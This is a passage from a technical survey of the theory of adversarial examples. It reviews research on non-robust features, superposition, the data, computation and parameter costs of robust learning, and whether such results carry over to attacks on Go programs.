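If the reliable feature is right with probability p, a classifier with error rate δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ × p / (1 − p). When p is 0.95, a classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches it.

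The trade-off is unavoidable in this set-up because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong, only the fragile features show when it is wrong, and the attacker can completely reverse all of them. If the reliable feature were right 99% of the time, a classifier could use it alone and be 99% accurate with or without an attack. More data would not help in the original task, because the cap applies to every possible classifier.

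Nobody has shown that photographs meet these conditions. Ilyas and colleagues describe another simple task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate and fragile one. Networks can therefore rely on fragile features even when a robust classifier would be just as accurate. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when they had few training pictures, most clearly for handwritten digits, and reduced it when they had many. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, it reduced ordinary accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The top RobustBench model of July 2026 classifies unaltered pictures more accurately than the 2019 robust network did, and has a robust accuracy of 75%. Ordinary networks have also improved since 2019, so robustness may still reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat, but the tradeoff is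 far less severe than in the artificial task.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcuts that predict the label only under the conditions of the training data. It proposes favouring features that cause the label, since these stay predictive when conditions change. This may work for shortcuts such as an object's typical background. But the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues studied still predicted labels on CIFAR-10.1, so at least some of them are predictive beyond a single dataset.

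### Why the same attack fools different networks

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, even those with a different design or different training pictures. The theory can explain this, because separately trained networks will tend to learn the same fragile features if those features belong to the data. In the artificial task, every accurate classifier must use the weak numbers, so shifting them all against the label fools every such classifier.

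Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each one on the next-class pictures, whose perturbations came from a network of the ResNet-50 design. They also trained the same designs on normal pictures. The designs that had learned most from the perturbations were then the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. This is a correlation across only five designs, but the theory predicted it.

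### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to make adversarial examples without any useful features. A standard attack changes a picture step by step to move the target network towards a chosen wrong label. Nakkiran also designed each step to keep ten other networks, trained in the same way from different random starts, confident in the correct label.

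With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the new attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, about as often as the standard attack (99.6%). But when Nakkiran tried the altered pictures on a freshly trained network, the standard attack produced the same wrong label 52.1% of the time and the new one only 0.8%. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. A network trained on the standard perturbations classified 23.7% of test pictures correctly. One trained on the new perturbations classified only 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label, because it had learned the visible rule instead.

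Nakkiran also built a task whose data have no fragile direction. The pictures are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A standard network trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training pictures failed on almost all test pictures after changes of 0.01, because it had bent its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels. After one pass through the data, before it had fitted those labels, the network was still robust.

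In a reply on the same page, Ilyas and colleagues say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They argue that their main claim still holds, because fixing every quirk of a network would leave the examples that exploit such features. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks or help train new ones, as their account of transfer predicts. The reply is fair, but it limits the theory, because a network could stop using fragile features and still be easy to fool, as the black and white pictures show.

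Nakkiran also objects to the definition itself. For every robust feature, there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all real data. For example, a feature could be a picture's average brightness plus a huge multiple of the amount of some pattern that never occurs in photographs. On photographs this feature equals the brightness, but an attacker can change it completely by adding a little of the pattern. Every data set therefore has useful non-robust features under the formal definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept a similar point, which they credit to Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). They answer that such artificial features could not have produced their results, because a network trained on the perturbations alone would then have failed on normal pictures. The case for the theory therefore rests on the experiment with mislabelled pictures more than on the definitions.

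### Other ways of learning from pictures

Li and colleagues asked whether the fragile features are useful for anything besides ordinary classification. They made one set of pictures with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust features, following Ilyas and colleagues. They then trained networks on each set by three methods that use no labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to recognize two altered copies of a picture as the same picture.
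- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts.
- Diffusion trains it to remove noise.

Finally, they trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with normal pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the results were as follows (1 would mean as good as normal pictures):

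| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with labels | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst result across all the methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not real features of the pictures.

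That conclusion depends on the demanding standard that a feature is real only if it helps every kind of learner. Ilyas and colleagues had limited their claim to training with labels from the start, and the new results do not contradict it. The way the non-robust pictures were made also favours the conclusion, because they came from networks trained with labels and so would not contain fragile features that only other methods use. When Li and colleagues extracted fragile features from a contrastive network instead, contrastive learning reached 60% accuracy with them on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training reached only 19%. Each method seems to find its own fragile features. This counts against the idea that fragility comes from the data alone, because the features a network learns also depend on its training objective.

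### Concepts that share directions

A different explanation starts with how a network stores what it has learned. A layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and there is good evidence that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of such lists. (Researchers in this area call the concepts features too.) A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. Networks can represent more concepts than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. If concept i has direction v_i, of length 1, and is active to a degree a_i, the network's reading of concept j is

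a_j + (the sum over all other concepts i of a_i × (v_i · v_j)).

The second term, interference, is usually small because few concepts are active in any one picture. But an attacker can slightly activate many concepts at once. If 100 concepts each overlap with a target concept by 0.1, activating each of them to 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5, even though the target is absent from the picture.

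Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, the packing of many concepts into fewer numbers, is linked to adversarial vulnerability. They used a small network that compresses 100 concepts into 20 numbers and then recovers them. The network packs in more concepts when fewer are active at once, so they could control superposition through the data. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The one clear exception was a dip in vulnerability when the network stored concepts in pairs of opposite directions. Robust networks were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

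Gorton and Lewis could not directly measure or change superposition in a full-size image network. Instead, they trained a second network to break the activations down into separate concepts. This worked better for robust networks, which suggests that robust networks contain less superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that other causes may contribute and that they don't know how large a part superposition plays.

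*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) derives the best attack on a simple network. To push the answer from class j to class k, the attacker should change each input number in proportion to how much its direction inside the network aligns with w_k − w_j, the difference between the directions of the two classes. Attacks found by the usual gradient method had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

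The same experiments suggest another explanation, that attacks transfer between networks when the networks arrange their directions similarly. When the input numbers were independent of each other, networks trained from different random starts arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The transfer rate was 98% when strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

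The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a narrow layer before the final decision. They compared the overlaps between class directions with the way successful attacks changed the scores of the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded on the wider networks, so overlap between class directions explains little about those attacks. Concepts may still overlap in earlier layers, which this comparison does not cover. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

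The results of Ilyas and colleagues are also consistent with superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations in the mislabelled pictures activate mixtures of useful concepts, from which a new network can learn. The two theories differ over the source of the fragility. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. If they are right, reducing superposition in a real network without changing the data should make it more robust. Gorton and Lewis say they had no method for doing this. Both explanations may be correct, since the correlations in the data help determine how a network arranges its concepts.

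### Shared directions in Atari agents

Programs that learn to act can have similar weaknesses. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, studied agents that play Atari games from the images on the screen. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical model of such a game.) No one knows the correct action for every screen, so Korkmaz judged attacks by their effect on the agent's score. A direction is highly sensitive if a small change in that direction, added to every screen, greatly lowers the agent's expected score, while random changes of the same size barely affect it.

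Korkmaz computed a sensitive direction from one randomly chosen screen and added it to every screen from a different playthrough, from a different game, or seen by an agent trained with a different algorithm. The directions carried over strongly from screen to screen and, in several cases, from one game to another. Adversarially trained agents shared sensitive directions with ordinary agents. Several directions pushed the agent towards the same action on many screens, as one would expect if they contained a pattern the agent normally associates with that action.

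Korkmaz reads this as evidence that the games share non-robust features. The experiments show that the weakness extends beyond one screen and sometimes beyond one game. But they include no counterpart to the mislabelled pictures, such as an agent that learns to play from the perturbations alone, so they don't show that the directions are useful. Similar network designs could also explain the shared weaknesses. The attacker in these experiments alters what the agent sees, which an opponent in a board game cannot do.

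### How much of the case for inherent exploitability this supports

For image classifiers trained only for accuracy, the theory explains why errors lie close to ordinary inputs, since a small change is enough to reverse a faint pattern. It also helps explain why attackers can find these errors with little effort. An attacker without access to a network can train another one on similar data and develop attacks on that one instead, because the two will probably share fragile features.

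Whether the weakness persists depends on how the model is repaired. Retraining with the same pictures and the same objective should bring it back, because the fragile features are still in the pictures and still predictive. Adversarial training changes the objective, and in the 2019 experiments it raised robust accuracy, measured at a distance of 0.5, from zero to 70.9%. How much data and computation such training needs is a separate question.

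The theory therefore applies at most to "every system trained this way", and only where the data contain fragile features that the training method can pick up. It does not prove that every learner must rely on such features. The cap of Tsipras and colleagues does apply to every classifier, but only for a data distribution that they designed to produce it. To apply the theory to a Go program, one would also have to identify a pattern that usually predicts the winner and that an opponent can reverse with legal moves. It is not obvious whether KataGo's misjudgement of rings fits that description.

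## Is robust learning impossible, or only costly?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust, but even the best of them fail on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why classifiers remain fragile:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding a robust classifier takes too much training data.
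3. The available data are enough to identify a robust classifier, but the computation takes too long.
4. A practical method exists, and nobody has discovered it yet.

The geometric theorems support the view that robust learning is impossible for data that meet their conditions. Other theorems show that robustness can require more examples, computation or parameters. A last group concerns training methods that produce a fragile classifier even though a robust one fits the data equally well.

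### The price in examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is y × θ plus noise, where θ is a template of d numbers that the learner does not know. The template has Euclidean length √d, so its entries are about 1 in size. Each entry of the input has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which may grow in proportion to d^(1/4). In high dimensions each entry is then mostly noise, but many entries together still reveal the label.

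A single training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose the input dimension d is one million, the noise level σ is 15 and every template entry is +1 or −1. The classifier then misclassifies about 5 in a million ordinary inputs. But its weights are nearly all noise, with an average size of 12. An attacker who may change every input entry by up to 0.25 can therefore shift the score by about 3 million, while a typical score is 1 million, so robust accuracy is practically zero. If the learner averages several examples, the noise in the weights partly cancels. Robust accuracy is about two thirds with 10 examples and above 99.99% with 20.

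Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to resist attacks that change each coordinate by at most ε lies between ε²√d / log d and ε²√d, up to constant factors. The lower bound holds for every learning method, however much computation it uses. The proof assumes that θ is random. After n examples, the learner's best prediction for the next positive input is a Gaussian distribution centered at some point z, and for the next negative input a Gaussian of the same shape centered at −z. When examples are few and noisy, every entry of z is close to zero. If no entry exceeds ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract z from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. The two distributions then coincide, and no classifier can do better than chance. The same perturbations work against every learner trained on the same examples, so adversarial examples in this task transfer between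 models.

The lower limit on the number of training examples is weak at practical sizes. In the case with a million dimensions, it does not rule out success with a single training example. It matters mainly because it shows that the number needed grows with the dimension.

Some other kinds of data can be learned robustly without the extra examples. In a second task, every entry is +1 or −1 and agrees with the template slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and it can learn from one example. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of training examples a network needed for robustness on them. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

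Unlabelled pictures can supply part of the data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into how often an attack changes the prediction and how often the prediction on the original input is wrong. Only the second part requires labels.

A shortage of training examples is consistent with some of the results on CIFAR-10. In 2018 experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, an adversarially trained network correctly classified all of the attacked training pictures but only 47% of the attacked test pictures. The best networks now do much better on the test pictures.

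### Robust votes from fragile members

The Gaussian task has one distribution. Learning theorists more often seek guarantees that hold for every distribution, and restrict the classifiers instead, for example to linear ones. The VC dimension v of a class of classifiers (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "positive above t" on a single number, v is 1, because no such rule labels the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative. A class is learnable in the ordinary sense exactly when v is finite, and the learner can then choose the member with the fewest errors on the training examples.

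The robust counterpart is to choose the member with the fewest errors on attacked training examples, which adversarial training tries to do. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this can fail even when v is 1 and some member is perfectly robust. In their construction, the inputs are all labelled positive and lie too far apart for an attacker to move two of them to the same point. Each member of the class labels every point positive except a few, each within the attacker's reach of one input. No two members share an exception. A learner that has seen only some of the inputs therefore cannot tell which member is robust on the others. By combining such classes, Montasser and colleagues obtained one for which no number of examples is enough.

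The difficulty comes from requiring the learner to output a member of the class. In the basic construction, a majority vote among any three members is right everywhere, because at most one is wrong at any point. A learner that may output something outside the class is called improper. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners succeed for every class with finite v and every kind of perturbation, although the number of examples in their proof could grow exponentially with v.

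Two papers from 2026 removed that exponential cost: Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. If some member of the class is perfectly robust, then on the order of

(v + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for a robust error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. (Here ε is an error rate, not a perturbation size.) Ordinary learning needs the same number, up to a constant factor, so in this worst-case sense robustness requires no additional data.

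Hanneke and Shaeiri take every possible subset of the training examples, find a member that is robustly correct on that subset, and let all these members vote. To analyse the vote, they leave out one example at a time and check whether an attacker could make the vote of the remaining subsets fail on it. At most 60v examples can fail this test, however large the sample:

1. Suppose q examples fail. For each, pick an altered version that the vote gets wrong. At least half of the members trained without the example misclassify this altered version, while every member trained with it is correct.
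2. Averaged over all subsets, a member is therefore wrong on at least a quarter of the q altered inputs. It follows that at least one subset in 16 yields a member that is wrong on a fifth of them or more.
3. A member can be wrong only on examples missing from its subset. Any one pattern of q/5 or more errors therefore comes from at most a share 2^(−q/5) of the subsets.
4. A class with VC dimension v can produce at most about (eq/v)^v different patterns on q inputs, where e is about 2.718. Once q reaches 60v, these patterns are too few and too rare to account for one subset in 16.

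This does not contradict Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so the guarantee for every distribution requires on the order of d examples. The Gaussian task requires fewer, about √d with an attacker and far fewer without one. Bubeck and colleagues had shown in 2018 that if one of N candidate classifiers is robust, on the order of log N examples are enough to find a robust one. They took this as evidence against the explanation that robust learning needs too much data.

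The vote instead requires a lot of computation. Ordinary learning needs only three training runs. For robust learning, Montasser showed that the number of robust training runs can be kept to the order of the dual VC dimension, which is the largest number of classifiers that can be made to give every possible combination of labels by varying the input. This is about the same as v for linear classifiers, but as large as 2^(v+1) − 1 for some classes. Montasser also proved that for some of these classes, a learner that relies on fewer robust training runs than this will sometimes fail, even with unlimited examples.

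Both results also assume that each run finds the best member exactly. And if a network can fit any labelling of its training pictures, its VC dimension is at least the number of pictures, so the guarantee is vacuous.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn also built a task in which computation is the obstacle to robust learning. Their theorem covers learners in the statistical query model. Such a learner can ask for the average of any function of the input and label, and it receives an answer with a small error, but it never sees individual examples. Gradient descent can work this way because it needs only average gradients.

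In their task, the inputs of both classes follow the same Gaussian distribution in nearly every direction. The classes are far apart in a few hidden directions, but by design many of their moments there match those of a Gaussian. One additional number in the input reveals the label. A learner can rely on that number when there is no attacker, but an attacker can overwrite it. Polynomially many examples in the input dimension d are enough to identify a robust classifier. Yet a statistical query learner needs exponentially many queries to find one, even if the answers are exponentially precise and the attacker can make only tiny changes.

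This result needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't cover methods that use individual examples, such as comparing an input with its nearest neighbours. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the hardness result to all polynomial-time learners, under the quadratic residuosity assumption. A number is a square modulo N if it is the remainder when some square is divided by N. The assumption applies when N is the product of two large secret primes. It holds that, after an easy test has excluded the obvious non-squares, no efficient algorithm can recognize the squares among the remaining numbers much better than by guessing.

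One class in their task consists of random bit strings, and the other of strings from the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which stretches a short random seed by repeatedly taking square roots modulo N and recording whether each is odd or even. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of N can tell the classes apart. An efficient algorithm that could do so without them would refute the assumption. The label again appears in one number that the attacker can overwrite.

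A robust classifier exists because the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all strings. If a generator turns seeds of 5,000 bits into strings of 10,000 bits, fewer than one in 10^93 random strings lies within 1,000 bit flips of any output. A classifier can therefore check whether a string is within 500 flips of an output, which still works if an attacker flips up to 500 bits. But this check may take an astronomically long time to run.

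*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out that knowing the primes does not fully solve this problem. The primes help to recognize an exact output, but after an attack the classifier has to try all nearby strings, which is practical for only a few flipped bits. The paper repairs the construction by using error-correcting codes to recover the original string. The new construction has an efficient classifier that withstands changes to an eighth of the bits, and it needs only the weaker assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The paper also constructs tasks in which every robust classifier is too slow to run.

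Degwekar and colleagues then proved a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient learner can find, the task can be used to build a one-way function. They would be very surprised if ordinary picture classification could be used to build cryptography, so they suggest that for natural tasks a practical method may exist that nobody has found yet. However, they count a task as hard only if a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. A task could be hard in a weaker sense without yielding any cryptography.

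### The price in parameters

A classifier can compute a score f(x) and answer by its sign. The Lipschitz constant L of f is the largest value of

|f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

over all pairs of inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is their Euclidean distance. In other words, it is the steepest slope of the score anywhere. If f(x) = 1 and L = 10, an attacker has to move x by at least 0.1 to change the answer. If L = 1, the attacker has to move it by at least 1.

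Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a small network cannot fit generic data with a gentle slope. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any kind of model with p parameters. Suppose the model learns from n examples in d dimensions, the labels contain noise with variance σ², and the model's mean squared error on the training examples is below σ² by an amount ε. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

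(ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. To get so far below the noise level, a model has to memorize some of the noise.

A data set the size of CIFAR-10 has 50,000 examples (n) and 3,072 input dimensions (d), so nd is about 154 million. If we ignore the other factors and scale the inputs to a length of about 1, a model with one parameter per example has a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. The minimum falls to 10 with 1.5 million parameters and reaches 1 only with 154 million. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about d times as many parameters as fitting it at all.

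The proof again uses concentration of measure, this time for functions. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1, and fix a function f before drawing the data. In a concentrated space, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. It can be close to +1 or to −1 on a large share of inputs, but not both, and the rarer value has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that f matches all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

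The law is nearly tight, because a model can fit the data smoothly with n(d + 1) numbers by storing all n examples and placing a gentle bump of the correct sign around each one. Far from the stored examples, however, the model's score is zero, so it predicts nothing there. A smooth fit to the training data therefore does not guarantee robust accuracy on new inputs.

The theorem also leaves several ways out:

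- **Less fitting.** A model that stops learning at the noise level is exempt. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) reports a related result: beyond a critical attack size, models that fit every training value exactly are less robust than the best possible ones.
- **Steepness in rare places.** The Lipschitz constant depends on the single steepest spot. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law therefore does not put an adversarial example near most inputs.
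- **Enormous parameters.** One number with enough digits can encode a whole library of smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke turned this idea into a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that breaks the law, so their theorem has to limit the size of the parameters.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the 2020 conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear neurons and parameters of any size. Each neuron adds a kink to the function along a flat boundary. Other neurons have no kink at most points on that boundary, so they can't cancel the jump in slope there. A function with Lipschitz constant L can't have a jump larger than 2L. A small L therefore limits every kink, even when the parameters are large, and keeps the set of possible functions small enough for the counting argument.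 The proof doesn't carry over to smooth neurons, whose effects can nearly cancel.

Other refinements change the assumptions about the data and the loss. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), extra parameters can help when the number of data points n is polynomial in the dimension d, but no model of any size fits noisy data smoothly once n grows faster than exponentially in d. With that many points in a bounded space, some points with different labels lie very close together. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a more recent extension to loss functions common in classification.

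Bubeck and Sellke also tried the law on real data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. ImageNet has 14 million pictures with roughly 200,000 numbers each. They guessed that the effective dimension, the number of directions in which pictures really vary, is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller. On that basis a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust ImageNet networks of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. Perhaps robust models did not exist simply because networks were too small. (The same arithmetic would make Go networks look too small as well.)

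The estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite a measurement of about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, well within the size range of networks at the time. They warn that such measurements may not suit the law, because data squeezed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. It is also unclear how much of the label variation in ImageNet counts as noise. The law concerns Euclidean distance and training error, whereas the experiments they compared it with measured robust accuracy under maximum distance.

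### Which classifier training finds

Even with enough data, computation and parameters, training still has to find a robust classifier, and it starts from random weights, which are fragile. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Shacham (2020) studied random networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative signals and pass positive ones on unchanged. They showed that when each layer is narrower than the one before, most inputs x have an adversarial perturbation of size on the order of ‖x‖/√d, and gradient descent with small steps finds it. The result uses the changed-prediction definition because a random network has not been trained for a task, so there are no correct answers to compare its outputs with.

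A random linear function shows where this distance comes from. Its weight vector w is unrelated to x, so the score is typically about ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ / √d in size. Moving the input along w changes the score by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so a step of about ‖x‖/√d brings it to zero. For 3,072 dimensions, that is 1.8% of the input's length. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to a wide range of layer widths at constant depth and showed that these networks are close to linear. The result requires some limit on depth, because certain very deep random networks give almost the same output for every input.

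Trained weights are no longer random, but training can itself produce fragile networks. After a network classifies all its training examples correctly, gradient descent on the usual losses keeps increasing the margin, which is the network's smallest score in favor of a correct answer, relative to the size of its weights. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) examines the effect in two-layer ReLU networks whose training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other. It shows that every such network that meets the mathematical conditions for a maximal margin fails under small Euclidean perturbations, even when a robust network of the same kind fits the same examples.

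The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier. Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100 and at right angles to all the others, with random labels of +1 or −1. The linear classifier with the largest margin uses the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label, as its weight vector. An attacker can move any training input across the decision boundary by shifting it about 3.2 along the direction of that vector, even though inputs with different labels are 141 apart. A two-layer network can instead have a separate neuron for each training input, which outputs zero unless the network's input is close to it. This network still classifies the training inputs correctly after any change smaller than 50.

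Adding parameters does not necessarily make a network robust. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied data that form clusters with nearly uncorrelated centres. Two-layer networks trained by gradient methods predicted new examples well but failed under small perturbations, even when they had many more parameters than training examples. Under the law of robustness, a smooth fit is impossible below a certain number of parameters, but the law does not imply that training a larger network will produce one.

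*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the clusters are at right angles and there are only two labels, gradient descent makes each neuron in such networks respond to an average of many cluster centres instead of separating them. An attacker can then change the network's answer by shifting an input against that average. If the training labels also identify each example's cluster, the network learns the clusters separately, and combining its answers gives a robust two-label classifier. More detailed labels can therefore change which classifier training produces, but collecting them takes extra work. All three theorems on trained networks concern two-layer networks and artificial data, so they do not show how much of the fragility of large image classifiers has the same cause.

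### Assumptions and scope

None of these results proves that every learned system is exploitable. Robust classifiers exist for all the learning tasks studied by Schmidt and colleagues, Bubeck and colleagues, and Vardi and colleagues. The law of robustness allows smooth models that are large enough or that do not fit the noise in their training data. In the table, v is the VC dimension.

| Result | Assumption | Conclusion | Scope and cost |
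|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Two noisy Gaussian classes; maximum distance | Robust learning takes about √d times as many examples, up to a logarithm | Every learning method, but only this kind of data; the cost is more examples |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | Finite v; a robust classifier in the class | A vote learns robustly with as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a constant | Every distribution and perturbation; the cost is repeated robust training |
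| Montasser, lower limit | The learner relies on robust training runs | Up to 2^(v+1) − 1 runs are necessary | The worst classes only; the cost is computation |
| Bubeck and colleagues, averages | Statistical query learner | Exponentially many queries | A constructed task; other methods may escape the cost |
| Bubeck and colleagues, cryptography | Quadratic residuosity | No polynomial-time learner is robust | A constructed task; the cost is computation beyond any practical limit |
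| Degwekar and colleagues | One-way functions exist | No polynomial-time learner is robust, although an efficient robust classifier exists | Constructed tasks; natural ones are unlikely to be hard in this sense |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Concentrated data, noisy labels, parameters of limited size | A smooth fit takes about nd parameters | Models that fit the noise; the cost is size |
| Shmalo | Two layers, straight-line neurons, sphere or Gaussian data | The same law, with parameters of any size | Models that fit the noise; the cost is more neurons |
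| Daniely and Shacham; Bartlett and colleagues | Random weights, limited depth | A small change alters the output | Untrained networks; no conclusion about the cost of repair |
| Vardi and colleagues; Frei and colleagues; *Feature Averaging* | Two-layer ReLU networks, gradient training, nearly unrelated inputs or clusters | Training selects a fragile network although a robust one exists | This training on this kind of data; the cost is a different method or more detailed labels |

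## Do the theorems still hold when the attacker must play legal moves?

The theorems so far describe an attacker who alters a finished input. A Go opponent can only make legal moves, and the victim moves between them. This changes the problem in four ways.

First, the adversary doesn't have to stay close to an ordinary position. It can steer the game anywhere that legal moves and the victim's replies allow. Tseng and colleagues therefore define a robust Go program by its blunders and the resources needed to attack it, rather than by distance from an ordinary position.

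Second, the adversary makes a long sequence of choices. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that a frozen victim turns a two-player game into a one-player problem, because the victim's replies become part of the environment in which the adversary looks for the best actions. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts a typical Go game at about 300 moves, with about 150 options at each. The adversary makes half of those moves, so even if the victim always answers the same situation in the same way, the adversary has roughly 150^150, or 10^326, games to choose from.

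Third, the victim searches, so an error in its network does no harm if the search corrects it. With unlimited search, a program would always find the best move, but a real search may never visit a good move to which the network assigns a low probability.

Finally, the rules of Go determine the correct answer for every position, which is who wins under best play, even if nobody can work out who that is. With an altered photograph, people have to judge whether it still shows a dog.

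The theorems also average over random inputs, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. If a deterministic program makes a rare blunder, an opponent who knows the moves that lead to it can repeat them in every game.

### Perfect play

The superko rule makes Go a finite game. Every new stone must create an arrangement that has not occurred before, there are at most 3^361 arrangements, and two passes in a row end the game. White usually receives a number of compensation points that includes a half, so there are no ties. Anyone with unlimited time could then label every situation as won or lost for the player to move:

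1. In a finished game, count the points.
2. Before that, a situation is won if at least one legal move leads to a situation that is lost for the opponent. Otherwise it is lost.
3. Work backwards in this way until the empty board has a label.

A "situation" here includes the earlier arrangements as well as the current one, because superko makes some moves illegal based on those earlier arrangements.

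A player who moves to a situation that is lost for the opponent whenever there is one follows a minimax strategy. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, this strategy needs no randomness, and an opponent gains nothing by knowing it in full. Any valid theorem that Go programs are exploitable must therefore include a premise that excludes perfect play.

A player with zero exploitability can still lose to a beginner. Suppose White can force a win from the empty board. Every strategy for Black then has the same worst case, a loss, so a minimax player could resign as Black on the first move and still have zero exploitability. Counting the margin instead of only the result removes this problem, because a player who maximizes the guaranteed margin at every move keeps every point that a weak opponent gives away.

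### Why a limited network may still face a trade-off

In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, accuracy and robustness conflict because the attacker can make an input from one class look exactly like an input from the other. This can't happen in Go. An adversary's stone may change who is winning, but the board and the game record still determine the answer. A program that always evaluated positions correctly would be perfectly accurate in ordinary games and perfectly robust against adversaries. Tseng and colleagues therefore see no fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness in Go.

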